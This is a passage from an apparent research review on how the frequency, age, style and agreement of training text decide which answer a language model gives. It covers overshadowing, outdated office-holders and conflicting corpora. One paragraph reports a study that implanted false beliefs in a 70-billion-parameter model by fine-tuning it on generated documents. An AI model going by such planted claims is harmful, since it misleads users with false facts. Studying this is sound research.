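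Chan and colleagues then changed the text so that all countries appeared about equally often. The early preference for frequent names weakened, and the models learned the task sooner. This is evidence that uneven frequencies caused the preference, but choosing different passages also changes their subject matter, so a corpus with fewer mentions of the United States also has less American politics in it.

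The same order appeared in OLMo 2, an earlier family of open models from the Allen Institute. In the first public version of its 32-billion-parameter model, frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers for 15 of 18 kinds of question, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the familiar name is usually wrong. The models with 13 and 32 billion parameters eventually learned to compare the areas of countries, but those with 1 and 7 billion never did.

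In these comparisons, further training favoured the right answer because it was also the best way to predict the text. When documents disagree about a boiling time, further training instead moves the model towards the proportion of documents that give each time. The result therefore doesn't show that bigger, better-trained models will stop preferring the common view. Even late in training, the small models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more familiar name.

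### When a common association displaces a rarer one

A model can fail to recall a fact it has learned because the question resembles a more common one. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked the Qwen model to name a very famous African researcher in machine learning. It named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. The model associates "famous researcher in machine learning" so strongly with Bengio that "African" had no effect on its answer.

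Zhang and colleagues call this knowledge overshadowing. In their set-up, two groups of true statements share most of their wording. Statements in the common group contain a distinguishing word a and lead to the answer A, while those in the rare group contain a different word b and lead to B. Overshadowing occurs when the model answers A to a prompt that contains b. They measure it with a ratio:

$$R = \frac{P(A \mid \text{shared words}, b)}{P(A \mid \text{shared words}, a)}$$

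The numerator is the rate of the error. Dividing by the rate at which the model gives A when A is right allows for models that haven't learned even the common answer. The proposed law is

$$R = \alpha \log \frac{r}{r_c}$$

where r is the number of common statements for each rare one, and α and $r_c$ are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of the imbalance thus adds the same amount to the error rate. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in models trained from scratch on artificial statements, at ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. The error rate also rose with the logarithm of the model's size, and with the length of the whole prompt relative to the distinguishing word. When they used the fitted formulas to predict errors in models fine-tuned on ordinary language, the predictions were off by 8% on average. The law can hold only over a limited range, since an error rate cannot rise indefinitely.

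Overshadowing can cause errors that frequency matching would not. In the training text, prompts with the word b always lead to B, so a model that matched frequencies in each context would never answer A to such a prompt. Overshadowing happens because the model fails to distinguish two contexts and applies the statistics of the more common one to both. The same failure could affect corrections. If someone asks how long to boil the bean "under the revised guidance", the word "revised" is a small part of a question that otherwise looks like hundreds of old recipes. A model that ignored the word would give the old time even though its training text linked the new guidance to thirty minutes. But the statements Zhang and colleagues used did not contradict each other, so they give no direct evidence that overshadowing affects corrections.

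They tested for the problem by deleting "African" from the question. If the answer stayed much the same, the model was probably not using the word. They then adjusted the model's output by lowering the scores of answers that were already likely without the word. On one set of questions prone to overshadowing, this raised the share of exact answers given by Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model from 21.6% to 49.5%.

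Overshadowing may also be temporary. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tracked models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters as they trained repeatedly on artificial statements. Overshadowing rose early, in some cases to almost 100%, and then fell. The researchers argue that common statements dominate the loss at first, but that once the model predicts those well, rare statements account for more of the remaining loss and training begins to correct the model's errors on them. Larger models showed overshadowing earlier but also recovered faster.

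That is hard to reconcile with the claim that larger models overshadow more, since Zhang and colleagues say they trained their models until the loss stopped improving. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, more lopsided ratios led to quicker recovery, but because the total amount of text was fixed, those corpora also contained fewer rare statements to learn. Recovery took repeated passes over the data and was slower with larger datasets. A model trained on trillions of tokens that include a rare correction only once or twice may not recover.

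### Well-known papers and recommendations

Popularity bias, the tendency to recall or recommend things because people mention them often, is easy to study in science because citations leave a record. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarizes experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models writing lists of references strongly favoured highly cited papers, but also more recent ones. In an earlier study of ChatGPT, described in *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025), the model also favoured highly cited work but preferred older publications. A preference for highly cited papers therefore doesn't necessarily make a model's suggestions old, since a recent paper can collect citations quickly.

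Models may also agree on favourites without seeing any sign of popularity. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic random selections of 30 papers and let them cite at most ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers invented the authors, shuffled the dates and hid the citation counts. The twelve most-cited of the 120 papers received between 23 and 30% of each model's citations, compared with the 15.6% expected from random choice. The models' preferences were largely the same, whichever company had built them.

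The models' agreement could in principle reflect good judgement. To test this, Alemohammad and colleagues gave 53 of the same tasks to eight experts, whose combined choices were almost as spread out as random ones (18.9% against 18.7%). However, one expert completed most of the tasks, and all the papers were about a single machine learning technique. The models may have learned from their training text which papers the field favours, or they may all tend to choose a certain kind of abstract. Alemohammad and colleagues say their results fit either explanation.

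The bias may differ when scientists use these tools. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that after Microsoft added GPT-4 to its Bing search engine in February 2023, Bing users reached references with fewer citations than before. Researchers who adopted language models also cited a more diverse literature, though the effect was not statistically significant in one of the three preprint archives. Search gives a model access to papers it would not recall by itself, and the researcher still decides what to cite. A model's bias when it writes from memory is therefore a poor predictor of the bias of a finished paper.

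### Whether frequency is the cause

Most of these findings are correlations. Facts that people repeat often may also be simpler or better written, and a model might learn them easily for that reason. Carlini and colleagues found an example when they repeated their analysis on T5, a family of models trained to fill in missing words. Passages with 138 to 158 copies were easier for the models than passages with 159 to 196. The less common group was mostly blank space, which is easy to predict.

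Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts were harder in themselves. People did best on those questions, whereas the models did worst on them. But the people had the relevant text in front of them, so the comparison shows that the questions were easy to understand and gives little evidence about how hard the facts are to remember.

A better check is to keep the questions the same, change the corpus, and train again. Kandpal and colleagues chose trivia questions at each level of frequency, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer (about 30% of the corpus), and trained a new model with 4.8 billion parameters. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had had many supporting documents. It changed little on questions that had had few, most of which the first model had already got wrong.

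In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made smaller, more precise changes to the training data. They took saved versions of OLMo 2 with 1 and 7 billion parameters, altered the next batch of training documents, and repeated a few hundred steps of training. One experiment tested facts that the model had originally learned during that batch. Replacing the documents that mentioned both a fact's subject and its answer lowered accuracy on those facts and hardly changed accuracy on others. Accuracy on the targeted facts was still 31 to 67 percentage points above what the model would have scored by always giving the most common answer. To stop the learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer, which was 17 to 44% of the batch.

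They also moved supporting documents forward from the following batch, and the model learned many of the facts earlier. For science exam questions, where a pair of names can't identify the relevant text, they found it with search methods. Replacing the 1,000 best matches for each question cut the smaller model's accuracy on one set of questions from 90% to 48%, where guessing would give about 25%. Exposure to relevant text clearly helps a model learn a fact, but the number of documents that seem to state the fact explains only part of the effect. This may be because earlier batches had already taught the model something, or because it combines information from several documents.

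These changes all alter coverage, but another experiment by Nadkarni and colleagues altered the balance between competing associations. They gave the model sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked whom the pronoun referred to. OLMo 2 did better when the pronoun fitted the stereotype of the profession. The researchers then changed the stereotypical pronouns to the opposite gender in the training documents that mentioned these professions, without changing the number of documents. After retraining, the gap in accuracy shrank in both models, for professions stereotyped as male and for those stereotyped as female.

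This is causal evidence that the balance of the text matters as well as the amount, but it falls well short of testing frequency matching. Nadkarni and colleagues swapped all the stereotypical pronouns at once, so they could not trace how the model's answers change as the proportion shifts from, say, 90% to 70%. They also retrained for only a few hundred steps near the start of pretraining. And although "he" and "she" compete for the same place in a sentence, a document that uses "he" for a developer does not contradict one that uses "she".

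## Which claim wins when training texts disagree

Testing frequency matching directly requires texts that contradict each other in known proportions. Krestnikov built such corpora from mathematics problems. Mathematics works well because a program can check which solution is right and list every wrong solution that its error-making procedure could produce.

### The same problems, solved rightly and wrongly

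The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors are random slips. For instance, a wrong solution might simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, all the errors in a given type of problem follow a single false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. Krestnikov trained models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters from scratch on each version, four times per size.

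For each problem, Krestnikov measured how much of the model's probability went to the correct solution:

$$\text{share} = \frac{C}{C + F}$$

C is the probability of the correct solution, and F is the combined probability of all the wrong solutions the error procedure could have produced for that problem. For random errors, there are 12 of these on average. Only one of them appears in the corpus, and it appears as often as the correct solution. A model that only matches frequencies therefore scores exactly 50%, however many wrong solutions F includes.

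When several wrong solutions split the probability between them, the usual one-to-one test overstates a model's preference for the correct one. Krestnikov measured this effect by replacing one false rule with two and choosing between them at random for each problem. The correct solution went from winning 47% of the comparisons to 79%, but its share of the probability barely changed (47.9% and 47.8%). An earlier version of the paper used that jump as its main evidence about why training favours correct solutions over random errors. Krestnikov no longer does, because the split probability explains it.

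| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | One-to-one wins, random errors | Correct share, one false rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When the errors were random, the largest model gave the correct solution nine percentage points more probability than frequency matching predicts. The smaller models showed no such preference, but the measure is biased against them because they waste probability on wrong solutions that never occurred, which could hide a small preference for the truth. On a related corpus with no errors, a 3.5-million-parameter model gave the correct solution only 64% of the total probability, compared with 99.7% for the largest. In a second corpus, where each problem appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution,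 the preference already appeared at 12 million parameters (57.6%) and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

The correct solution had no advantage over a single false rule at any size. Its share was slightly below 50%, largely because the false solutions were about half a token shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, its share ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, trained on a similar corpus, also split their probability about evenly between the truth and the false rule.

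The result also held for ordinary prose. Krestnikov took paragraphs from Wikipedia and replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mix of true and altered paragraphs preferred the true version in 46 to 49% of new pairs. The one-to-one test is fair here because each paragraph had only one false version.

### Which errors lose out

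It is still unclear why random errors lose. Krestnikov originally proposed that training favours whichever set of answers takes less information to describe, but the two experiments designed to show this did not.

A false rule can lose to the truth even when it is perfectly consistent. In one corpus, the false rule added the same constant to the first product in each arithmetic problem and left the rest of the working correct. The correct solution still got 62.6% of the probability in the smallest model and 55.6% in the largest. Each problem had only one possible wrong solution, about as long as the correct one, so neither length nor a split of probability among several wrong solutions can explain the result. Krestnikov has no other explanation.

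Another experiment suggests that models give correct solutions less probability when the errors are predictable. The wrong solutions added one of ten constants to a product, and the last digit of a number in the problem determined which constant. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters could learn this pattern, and they gave the correct solution 43 to 45% of the total probability. The correct solution got 54 to 57% when the errors were random, and 48 to 49% when the constant depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn.

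A share below 50% doesn't mean these models favored the false answer. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct solution still had 65% of the probability when compared only with the wrong solution that the pattern produced. The models may have shifted probability from the correct answer to other wrong ones. The two corpora also contained different problems, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

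### When the right answer is in the minority

Equal numbers are a special case, and the worry about outdated views concerns a correction that is outnumbered. Krestnikov tested this by giving each problem one, two or four different random errors alongside its correct solution, in models with 86 million parameters:

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share predicted by frequency matching | Actual correct share | Correct share, equal lengths only |
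| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

(The first row is below the earlier 59.0% because this test included some problems that the main one left out.) The correct solution's share of the probability was always higher than its share of the text, so exact frequency matching fails for scattered errors. The weaker version of the hypothesis holds, because the correct solution's share of the probability fell as wrong solutions became more common. With four errors per correct solution, the wrong answers together had 64% of the probability. But they differed from each other, and the correct solution still beat a given wrong one in 76% of comparisons. A minority answer can therefore be the most likely single answer when the majority is split among different answers.

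An outdated doctrine is usually more like the single false rule, which the models favored when most solutions followed it. Krestnikov tested this only at the smallest model size, 3.5 million parameters. When 60, 70 or 80% of the solutions in the training corpus followed the false rule, the models preferred the false solution in 72, 85 and 90% of pairs. These percentages count pairs and don't measure probability, so they can't show whether 80% of the texts produced a probability of 0.8. A model that matched the training frequencies exactly would have preferred the false solution in every pair. Still, this experiment is the closest one here to a correction outnumbered by a consistent older view.

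### How style and agreement affect which text wins

Krestnikov's right and wrong solutions looked alike, but a food agency's notice looks very different from a recipe blog. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether such differences matter when both claims are equally common. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting versions of five facts: birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer. Five texts in one style gave the first version, and five in another style gave the second. They then fine-tuned Llama 2, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, on these texts and checked to which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability in a short, plain sentence.

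The model preferred the newspaper-style version to the novel-style one for 64% of the facts, and to the social media version for 61%. Scientific reports did about as well as newspapers. The model preferred correctly spelled texts to badly spelled ones 60% of the time. The preference for newspapers over novels persisted when the test sentences were written like a novel, so matching the style of the test sentences does not fully explain it. This preference ranged from 80% for birth dates to 55% for employers. It was stronger in larger models of the Pythia family, and it also appeared in two Chinese models tested in Chinese.

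Frequency alone cannot explain these results, since the two versions were equally common. If the same preference operates in pretraining, a model could give more weight to an agency's notice that gives the figure as thirty minutes than to a carelessly written blog post that gives it as ten. But the preference would not favor the notice over the same agency's earlier leaflet, which was just as formal and gave the old figure.

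Li and colleagues suspected that models learn more from kinds of text that agree with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they attributed contradictory biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers, A and B. For some people, they added neutral texts that mostly backed group A. For others, the training data contained only one text from each group. When the neutral texts backed both groups equally, the fine-tuned model had no preference between them. As the backing shifted towards A, the model increasingly favoured A's version for the people without neutral texts as well. The same effect appeared when the groups differed only in whether a publication's volume number was above or below 1,000.

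The same method could undo preferences from pretraining. The model's preference for newspapers disappeared when the added texts supported newspaper-style and novel-style biographies equally, and it reversed when nine in ten supported the novels.

The majority may therefore influence a model both by repeating a claim and by making the texts that agree with the majority more persuasive on other questions. A source that announces a correction before anyone else would start at a disadvantage. But a food agency publishes on many subjects, and if most of its other statements agree with the corpus, one early correction should make its texts only slightly less persuasive. Li and colleagues used invented biographies and fine-tuning, so the strength of these effects in pretraining is unknown.

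### Whether models learn whom to trust

In *Formality is Favored*, the conflicting texts and the evidence about the sources came in the same round of training. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, put them in separate rounds. They gave famous people random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about each alias. One random string marked the definitions that agreed with the answers, and another marked those that contradicted them. In a second round, the model saw only new definitions, marked with the same strings. It later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions carried the string that had marked correct definitions in the first round.

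The model had thus learned to learn more from one source, although nothing in the second round rewarded this. The effect was small, first became noticeable at about a billion parameters, and grew with model size. The researchers could not explain one result that doesn't fit this pattern. When they asked the model directly whom an alias referred to, definitions marked with a completely new string worked better than those marked with the reliable string.

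A model can also learn a source's mistakes because the source is usually reliable. When the strings were accurate 95% of the time, the model absorbed wrong definitions from the usually reliable source more than correct ones from the usually unreliable source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a source repeating a common misunderstanding could look reliable simply because many other texts agree with it.

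A larger model showed much less sensitivity to sources. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 generated documents supporting a false claim, mixed with ordinary web text. They then rewrote the documents to cite real institutions, invented ones or none at all, which made no clear difference to how well the model adopted the claim. It mattered more that the documents stated the claim directly and were consistent with each other. This doesn't settle whether sources matter in a dispute, because no documents for the other side were deliberately included in this training. (When conflicting claims appear in the prompt itself, models do favour more credible sources, as *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found.)

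A model might also learn to recognize truthful writers in general. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that models group writers who tend to be right into a truthful "persona", using features such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. They tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced TruthfulQA in 2021 with early evidence that models repeat popular falsehoods, and found that larger models were generally less truthful. Later work found that truthfulness rose again beyond a certain size, so the original trend is a poor guide to current models. Common misconceptions also need not be outdated, as many were never accepted by experts.

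Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, an early open assistant, on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions. On unrelated TruthfulQA questions, truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers reduced them to 10%, and training on ordinary quiz questions did not help. True answers about blood types cannot teach a model about the climate, so the training probably changed which of its existing answers Alpaca gave. However, on a different set of misconceptions the gain was only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Some of the improvement may come from learning patterns specific to TruthfulQA, such as how often "no" is the right answer.

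A second experiment used small models trained on equations by imaginary authors. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, and an author could be right about some operators and wrong about others. When some authors were right about nearly everything, the model predicted that a reliable author would also be right about an operator that this author had never used. When each author was right about a different set of operators, there was no clear pattern. Probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's activations before it produced either, so at least in this small model, the answer it did not give was still represented.

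Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show how a model can learn to distinguish true statements from false ones. They trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tended to occur with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorized individual facts, and later learned to separate true from false because this helped it predict what came next.

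Outdated claims are a hard case for this mechanism. A superseded medical textbook contains many true statements about anatomy and was written by people who were reliable by ordinary standards. A model that recognizes truthful writers could become better at rejecting conspiracy theories and still accept the textbook's obsolete treatments.

### The argument from consistent error

These results support an argument for why outdated views might persist in language models:

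1. An outdated doctrine is consistent and widely repeated.
2. Training does not reliably filter out consistent errors.
3. Therefore, an outdated doctrine may survive training, and may become the default answer.

The first premise is true of only some doctrines. A boiling time of ten minutes can appear unchanged in hundreds of recipes. But if cooks had variously recommended eight, ten and fifteen minutes, the old advice would be scattered, and the experiments with random errors suggest that a single new figure would then do better than its share of the text would predict. People who reject an old norm often disagree about what should replace it, however, so the replacements may be scattered while the old norm is consistent. Krestnikov never tested a scattered truth against a single error, but nothing in the results suggests that a scattered truth would avoid the same disadvantage.

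A doctrine can also be internally consistent but still conflict with the rest of the corpus. When Krestnikov added steps that checked the false rules against other kinds of mathematics, the correct solution won 61 to 71% of comparisons, up from about half. Krestnikov did not measure the share of probability in this experiment, so the result is only suggestive. It points to a difference between a discarded scientific theory, which may conflict with thousands of documents about later experiments, and an obsolete boiling time, which conflicts with very few.

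Krestnikov's corpora support the second premise well, except for the one false rule that lost. But they don't show a bias towards the error. With equal numbers of texts, the false rule got about half the probability, and it needed a majority to become the usual answer. So the argument depends on how common the old doctrine is in the corpus, which varies from claim to claim. Style and source can also affect which claim wins, but they would help a correction only if it looked more trustworthy than the view it replaced. Dates could distinguish a correction from the older view. Li and colleagues' model learned to use volume numbers, but it favoured whichever volumes agreed with the majority, and for an outdated claim those would be the old ones.

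Findings from small models and invented facts may not hold for the models people use. The best evidence that they do comes from Slocum and colleagues, whose 70-billion-parameter model came to believe many false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. It used these claims in practical tasks and defended them when a second model argued the opposite. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a new law of gravity, were much less robust. A doctrine that experts once accepted is probably more like the baking temperature, so a large model's general knowledge may offer little protection against it.

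Those false claims had a large advantage, however, because the model saw thousands of documents about a single claim after pretraining had finished, and later training can override earlier training. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on false versions of facts it already knew. Afterwards it gave only the new answer for 29% of those facts, only the old one for 12%, both for 37% and neither for the rest. Pretraining mixes old and new documents, so an outdated doctrine does not normally have the advantage of coming last.

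Models also seem to handle conflicts about real facts differently from conflicts about invented ones. Pham and colleagues trained models on conflicting claims, then tried to change their answers by copying in activations from models that had seen only one side. In GPT-2 XL, copying at one late layer changed 21% of the answers about invented people and 9% of those about real subjects. Components specialized in one of the two competing facts were also much more common for the invented people. Experiments with made-up biographies may therefore make conflicts inside a model look simpler than they are for real facts.

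None of these experiments used moral text, and Slocum and colleagues list normative beliefs among the questions their work leaves open. Krestnikov's measure would be hard to apply to moral text because it requires a complete list of the wrong answers. It failed even on Wikipedia paragraphs with about 2,800 possible wrong names, where a model trained on no false text gave the right name less than 6% of the total. Writers on morality also quote old norms to condemn them, and people dispute which answers are right.

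In most of Krestnikov's corpora, a consistent false rule did as well as the truth when the two were equally common, and better when the false rule was more common. If moral text works the same way, a widely repeated moral view would tend to become the model's default whether it was right or wrong, and being right would not help a better-reasoned minority view.

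## Why answers are often older than the training cutoff

A change of officeholder is easier to study than a change in morals because nobody disputes which answer is current. After such a change, the old answer can still appear on far more pages than the new one, even if every page was accurate when it was written.

### How old answers accumulate

Suppose people publish 100 web pages a year that name a country's finance minister. One minister serves for six years, and a successor takes over 21 months before a model's knowledge cutoff. The corpus then contains 600 pages that name the first minister and 175 that name the second, so the current answer's share is

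$$\frac{175}{600 + 175} \approx 23\%$$

Under frequency matching, the model would name the former minister in 77% of its answers to a plain question. With greedy decoding, it would do so every time. The successor's pages get no extra weight for being newer, because pretraining normally mixes pages from all years instead of taking them in date order. If pages keep appearing at the same rate, the successor would need six years in office to have as many as the former minister.

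The result depends on how much people write about each minister, and when. If the successor attracted 300 pages a year, the current answer would have 47% of the text. Delays in writing reduce its share. Suppose that half the pages about any month in office appear immediately and the other half appear evenly over the next five years. By the cutoff, people would have written 91% of what they will ever write about the first minister's term, but only 59% of what they will write about the successor's first 21 months. At the original page rates, the current answer's share would fall to about 16%.

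Text about a year may take a long time to build up. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) counted phrases of the form "In 2015" in the pretraining data of OLMo 2, which runs to December 2023. The most common year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second. This is only a rough sign of the delay, because people may have particular reasons to mention 2008, such as the financial crisis.

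Counting how often each minister is named also exaggerates the old answer's advantage. Pages written after a handover usually call the outgoing minister "former", and a model can learn from that word. By contrast, pages that repeat a superseded drug dose are rarely marked as outdated. If ministers change every two years, the old text is split between several people. If three earlier ministers had 200 pages each and the current one had 175, each earlier minister would be only slightly ahead, and the model might name any of the four.

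### Llama 2 and the answers of 2019

In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tested models on facts that change often. They used dated tables from Wikipedia to create 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. The questions mentioned no date. The researchers compared each response with the right answer for every year, scoring the overlap in words from 0 to 100.

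The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, had a stated training cutoff of September 2022, but its responses best matched the answers for 2019. It scored 17.2 against the 2022 answers and 55.9 when the researchers compared each response with whichever year fitted it best, so the model often gave answers that had once been right. The second score is somewhat inflated because each test question had about 17 different answers, which gave a wrong guess many chances to match one.

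The model might not have learned the 2022 answers, or it might have learned them but still given older ones. To find out, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers. They chose questions for which the model had already come close to the 2022 answer in at least one of ten attempts. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, and again no question mentioned a year. Fine-tuning raised the model's score against the 2022 answers from 17.2 to 27.9.

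Fine-tuning a model on who held one set of offices in 2022 can't teach it who held a different set, so the gain suggests that the model had already learned many of the newer answers in pretraining and that fine-tuning made it more likely to use them. Two checks support this. The gain was no larger for test questions that resembled the training questions, and fine-tuning on answers from random years did not move the model towards the present. Adding "as of year 2022" to each question, along with five example answers, worked almost as well without any fine-tuning (27.4).

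Llama 2 therefore probably gave some old answers because older text outweighed the newer answers in its training data. In other cases, the newer answer may have been missing from the data or too rare for the model to learn. Even after fine-tuning, the model scored about half as high when only 2022 answers counted as when an answer from any year did. Zhao and colleagues also found it easier to train the model towards 2019 than towards 2022, which they attribute to the small amount of text about the most recent facts. They could not inspect Llama 2's corpus, so they could not say which newer answers it contained.

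Fine-tuning could also make answers older. Training on 2010 answers raised the model's score for that year 2.8-fold, so the model evidently retained answers from several periods. Training on Natural Questions, a widely used set of questions and answers, shifted the model's answers towards 2017, probably because much of the set dates from around then. Old examples in post-training can therefore give an assistant outdated default answers, whatever the mix of old and new text in its pretraining data.

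### Old pages in new web crawls

*Dated Data* examined both models and their corpora. The researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. For each version, they measured a model's perplexity, which is derived from the loss and is low when the model predicts the text well. They defined the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia as the month whose versions it predicted best.

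For models trained on the Pile, the effective cutoff was March 2020, the date of the copy of Wikipedia in that corpus. RedPajama, another open model, had a copy from March 2023 in its corpus, but it best predicted the articles as they stood in mid-2019. Over 80% of the text in its corpus that resembled any version of the articles came from versions older than 2023.

Researchers have identified two reasons why a model's answers are often older than its training cutoff. One is that filters miss near-duplicates, some of which differ only in spacing or citation numbers. The developers of a model called FalconRW excluded Wikipedia's own site, but other sites had republished its articles, and the model best predicted versions from around January 2020. The other reason is that each web crawl includes old pages. A crawl made in 2023 also collects pages that nobody has updated for years, and the researchers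 found Wikipedia text from as far back as 2016 in such crawls. A developer who adds a new crawl to make a model more current therefore also adds a lot of old text.

Duplicates can also keep a model current. The Pile's developers deliberately included a then-recent copy of Wikipedia three times. Pythia models trained on the Pile had a later effective cutoff than Pythia models trained on the same corpus without duplicates. This is fairly direct evidence that the number of copies of each version of a text affects which version a model predicts best, although removing duplicates also changed the rest of the corpus.

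New York Times articles did not show the lag seen with Wikipedia. For models whose data ended in 2020, perplexity began to rise in articles published early that year, as the models' stated cutoffs would suggest. A newspaper article normally has only one version, so a model doesn't also learn from many older versions of it, as it does with Wikipedia articles.

However, perplexity over a whole article mostly reflects its wording. A model could have lower perplexity on the 2019 version of a city's article than on the 2023 version and still name the new mayor when asked.

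### Why one model can seem to have several dates

van Adrichem and colleagues applied the perplexity method to newer models from the OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families, all with cutoffs in December 2023. The dates it gave were between 37 and 63 months too early. They then tried a test based on grammar. They gave base models openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of past-tense verbs ("was") with that of present and future ones ("is", "will"). The first year for which the present and future forms were more likely served as the model's implied current year.

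Across 13 base models, the implied year was off by about 10 months on average, compared with 2.7 years for the perplexity method. The implied year also changed with the training text. OLMo 2 is pretrained in two stages, the second on a smaller and more selective collection. Counting the tenses used with each year places the switch from past to present at 2017 or 2020 in the first-stage text, depending on the counting method, and at 2023 or 2024 in the second. Between the two stages, the two models' implied years moved from 2021 and 2022 to 2023 and 2024.

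Corpus frequencies could shape both results even though one is years out of date and the other is nearly current. The difference is likely because the tense test involves little competition from old text. Few people wrote about 2021 before it arrived, and those who wrote about it afterwards mostly used the past tense. But people have asked "Who is the finance minister?" in the same words every year, so the corpus contains competing answers from all those years. This explanation would fit frequency matching within each context, though van Adrichem and colleagues did not test it.

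The year a fine-tuned model states when asked for the date comes from the example conversations used in fine-tuning. The OLMo 2 base models gave widely varying years, averaging between 2011 and 2016. After fine-tuning, they consistently gave 2023, the most common year in the conversations. Shifting all the years in the conversations shifted the stated year too. Whether a model gives the right year is therefore a poor guide to how current its other answers are.

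### How the age of pretraining text affects later performance

Comparisons between released models can't isolate the effect of the training text's age, because the models also differ in size and design. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained otherwise identical models with 1.5 billion parameters on web snapshots ending in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then fine-tuned each on five tasks involving news, tweets or scientific papers, using training and test material sorted by year.

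Each year between the pretraining snapshot and the test material lowered scores by about 0.4 points on average. A one-year gap between the fine-tuning examples and the test material lowered them by about 2.8 points, but fine-tuning on examples from the right year did not remove the effect of the older pretraining text. Scores also fell when the snapshot was newer than the test material, though less steeply. For example, the 2022 model did worse than older ones on material from the Obama years. Models with only 20 million parameters showed no clear effect. Longpre and colleagues suggest this is because such small models can't make use of subtle differences between periods.

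These tasks did not test facts that had changed, so the results can't show whether old answers outweighed new ones. But the results do help explain why fine-tuning improved Llama 2's answers without making them fully current.

*Set the Clock*, *Dated Data* and the experiments by Longpre and colleagues all used models that are now old, so the lags they measured should not be applied to current models. The mechanisms they describe could still affect any model trained on web text spanning many years.

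### Five kinds of answer

A wrong answer about an office-holder can reveal something about its cause if the dates of every holder's term are known. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, used the dated records in Wikidata, a public database, to write 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, company chairs and owners. Each question named a year between 2010 and 2026. They put the questions to six assistants with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024, and sorted the answers by whether the right answer had changed since the model's cutoff. The examples here are from a small Llama 2 model:

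| Category | Changed since the cutoff? | What the model answered | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Chair of the Bank of England in 2014: Carney |
| Anachronism | No | A wrong holder whose term ended before the cutoff | Owner of Dynabook in 2020: Toshiba (right answer: Sharp) |
| Stale recall | Yes | A holder whose term ended before the cutoff | Coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026: Tuchel (right answer: Luis Enrique) |
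| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Governor of Pennsylvania in 2024: Wolf (right answer: Shapiro) |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on record as a holder | Coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026: Bilić (right answer: Jelavić) |

The Pennsylvania answer is what one would expect from the training cutoff alone, because Wolf was still governor when the model's training text ended. The cutoff does not fully explain the Paris answer. The training text could not have shown who would coach the club in 2026, but Tuchel had left before the cutoff, and text naming a later coach was available. That text may have been in the training corpus but outweighed by older text naming Tuchel.

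Across the six models, Elbadry and colleagues recorded 454 stale recalls and 396 obsolete-current answers. So on questions about changes after the cutoff, slightly more than half of the answers that named a real former holder were older than the cutoff required. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show that older text outweighed a correction in all 454 cases. The researchers did not search the models' corpora, and a small model may never have learned who succeeded the coach of a minor club. A guess is also more likely to match a stale answer, because a post can have many past holders but usually only one at the cutoff. Guessing was probably common, because another 2,139 answers to these questions matched nobody on record.

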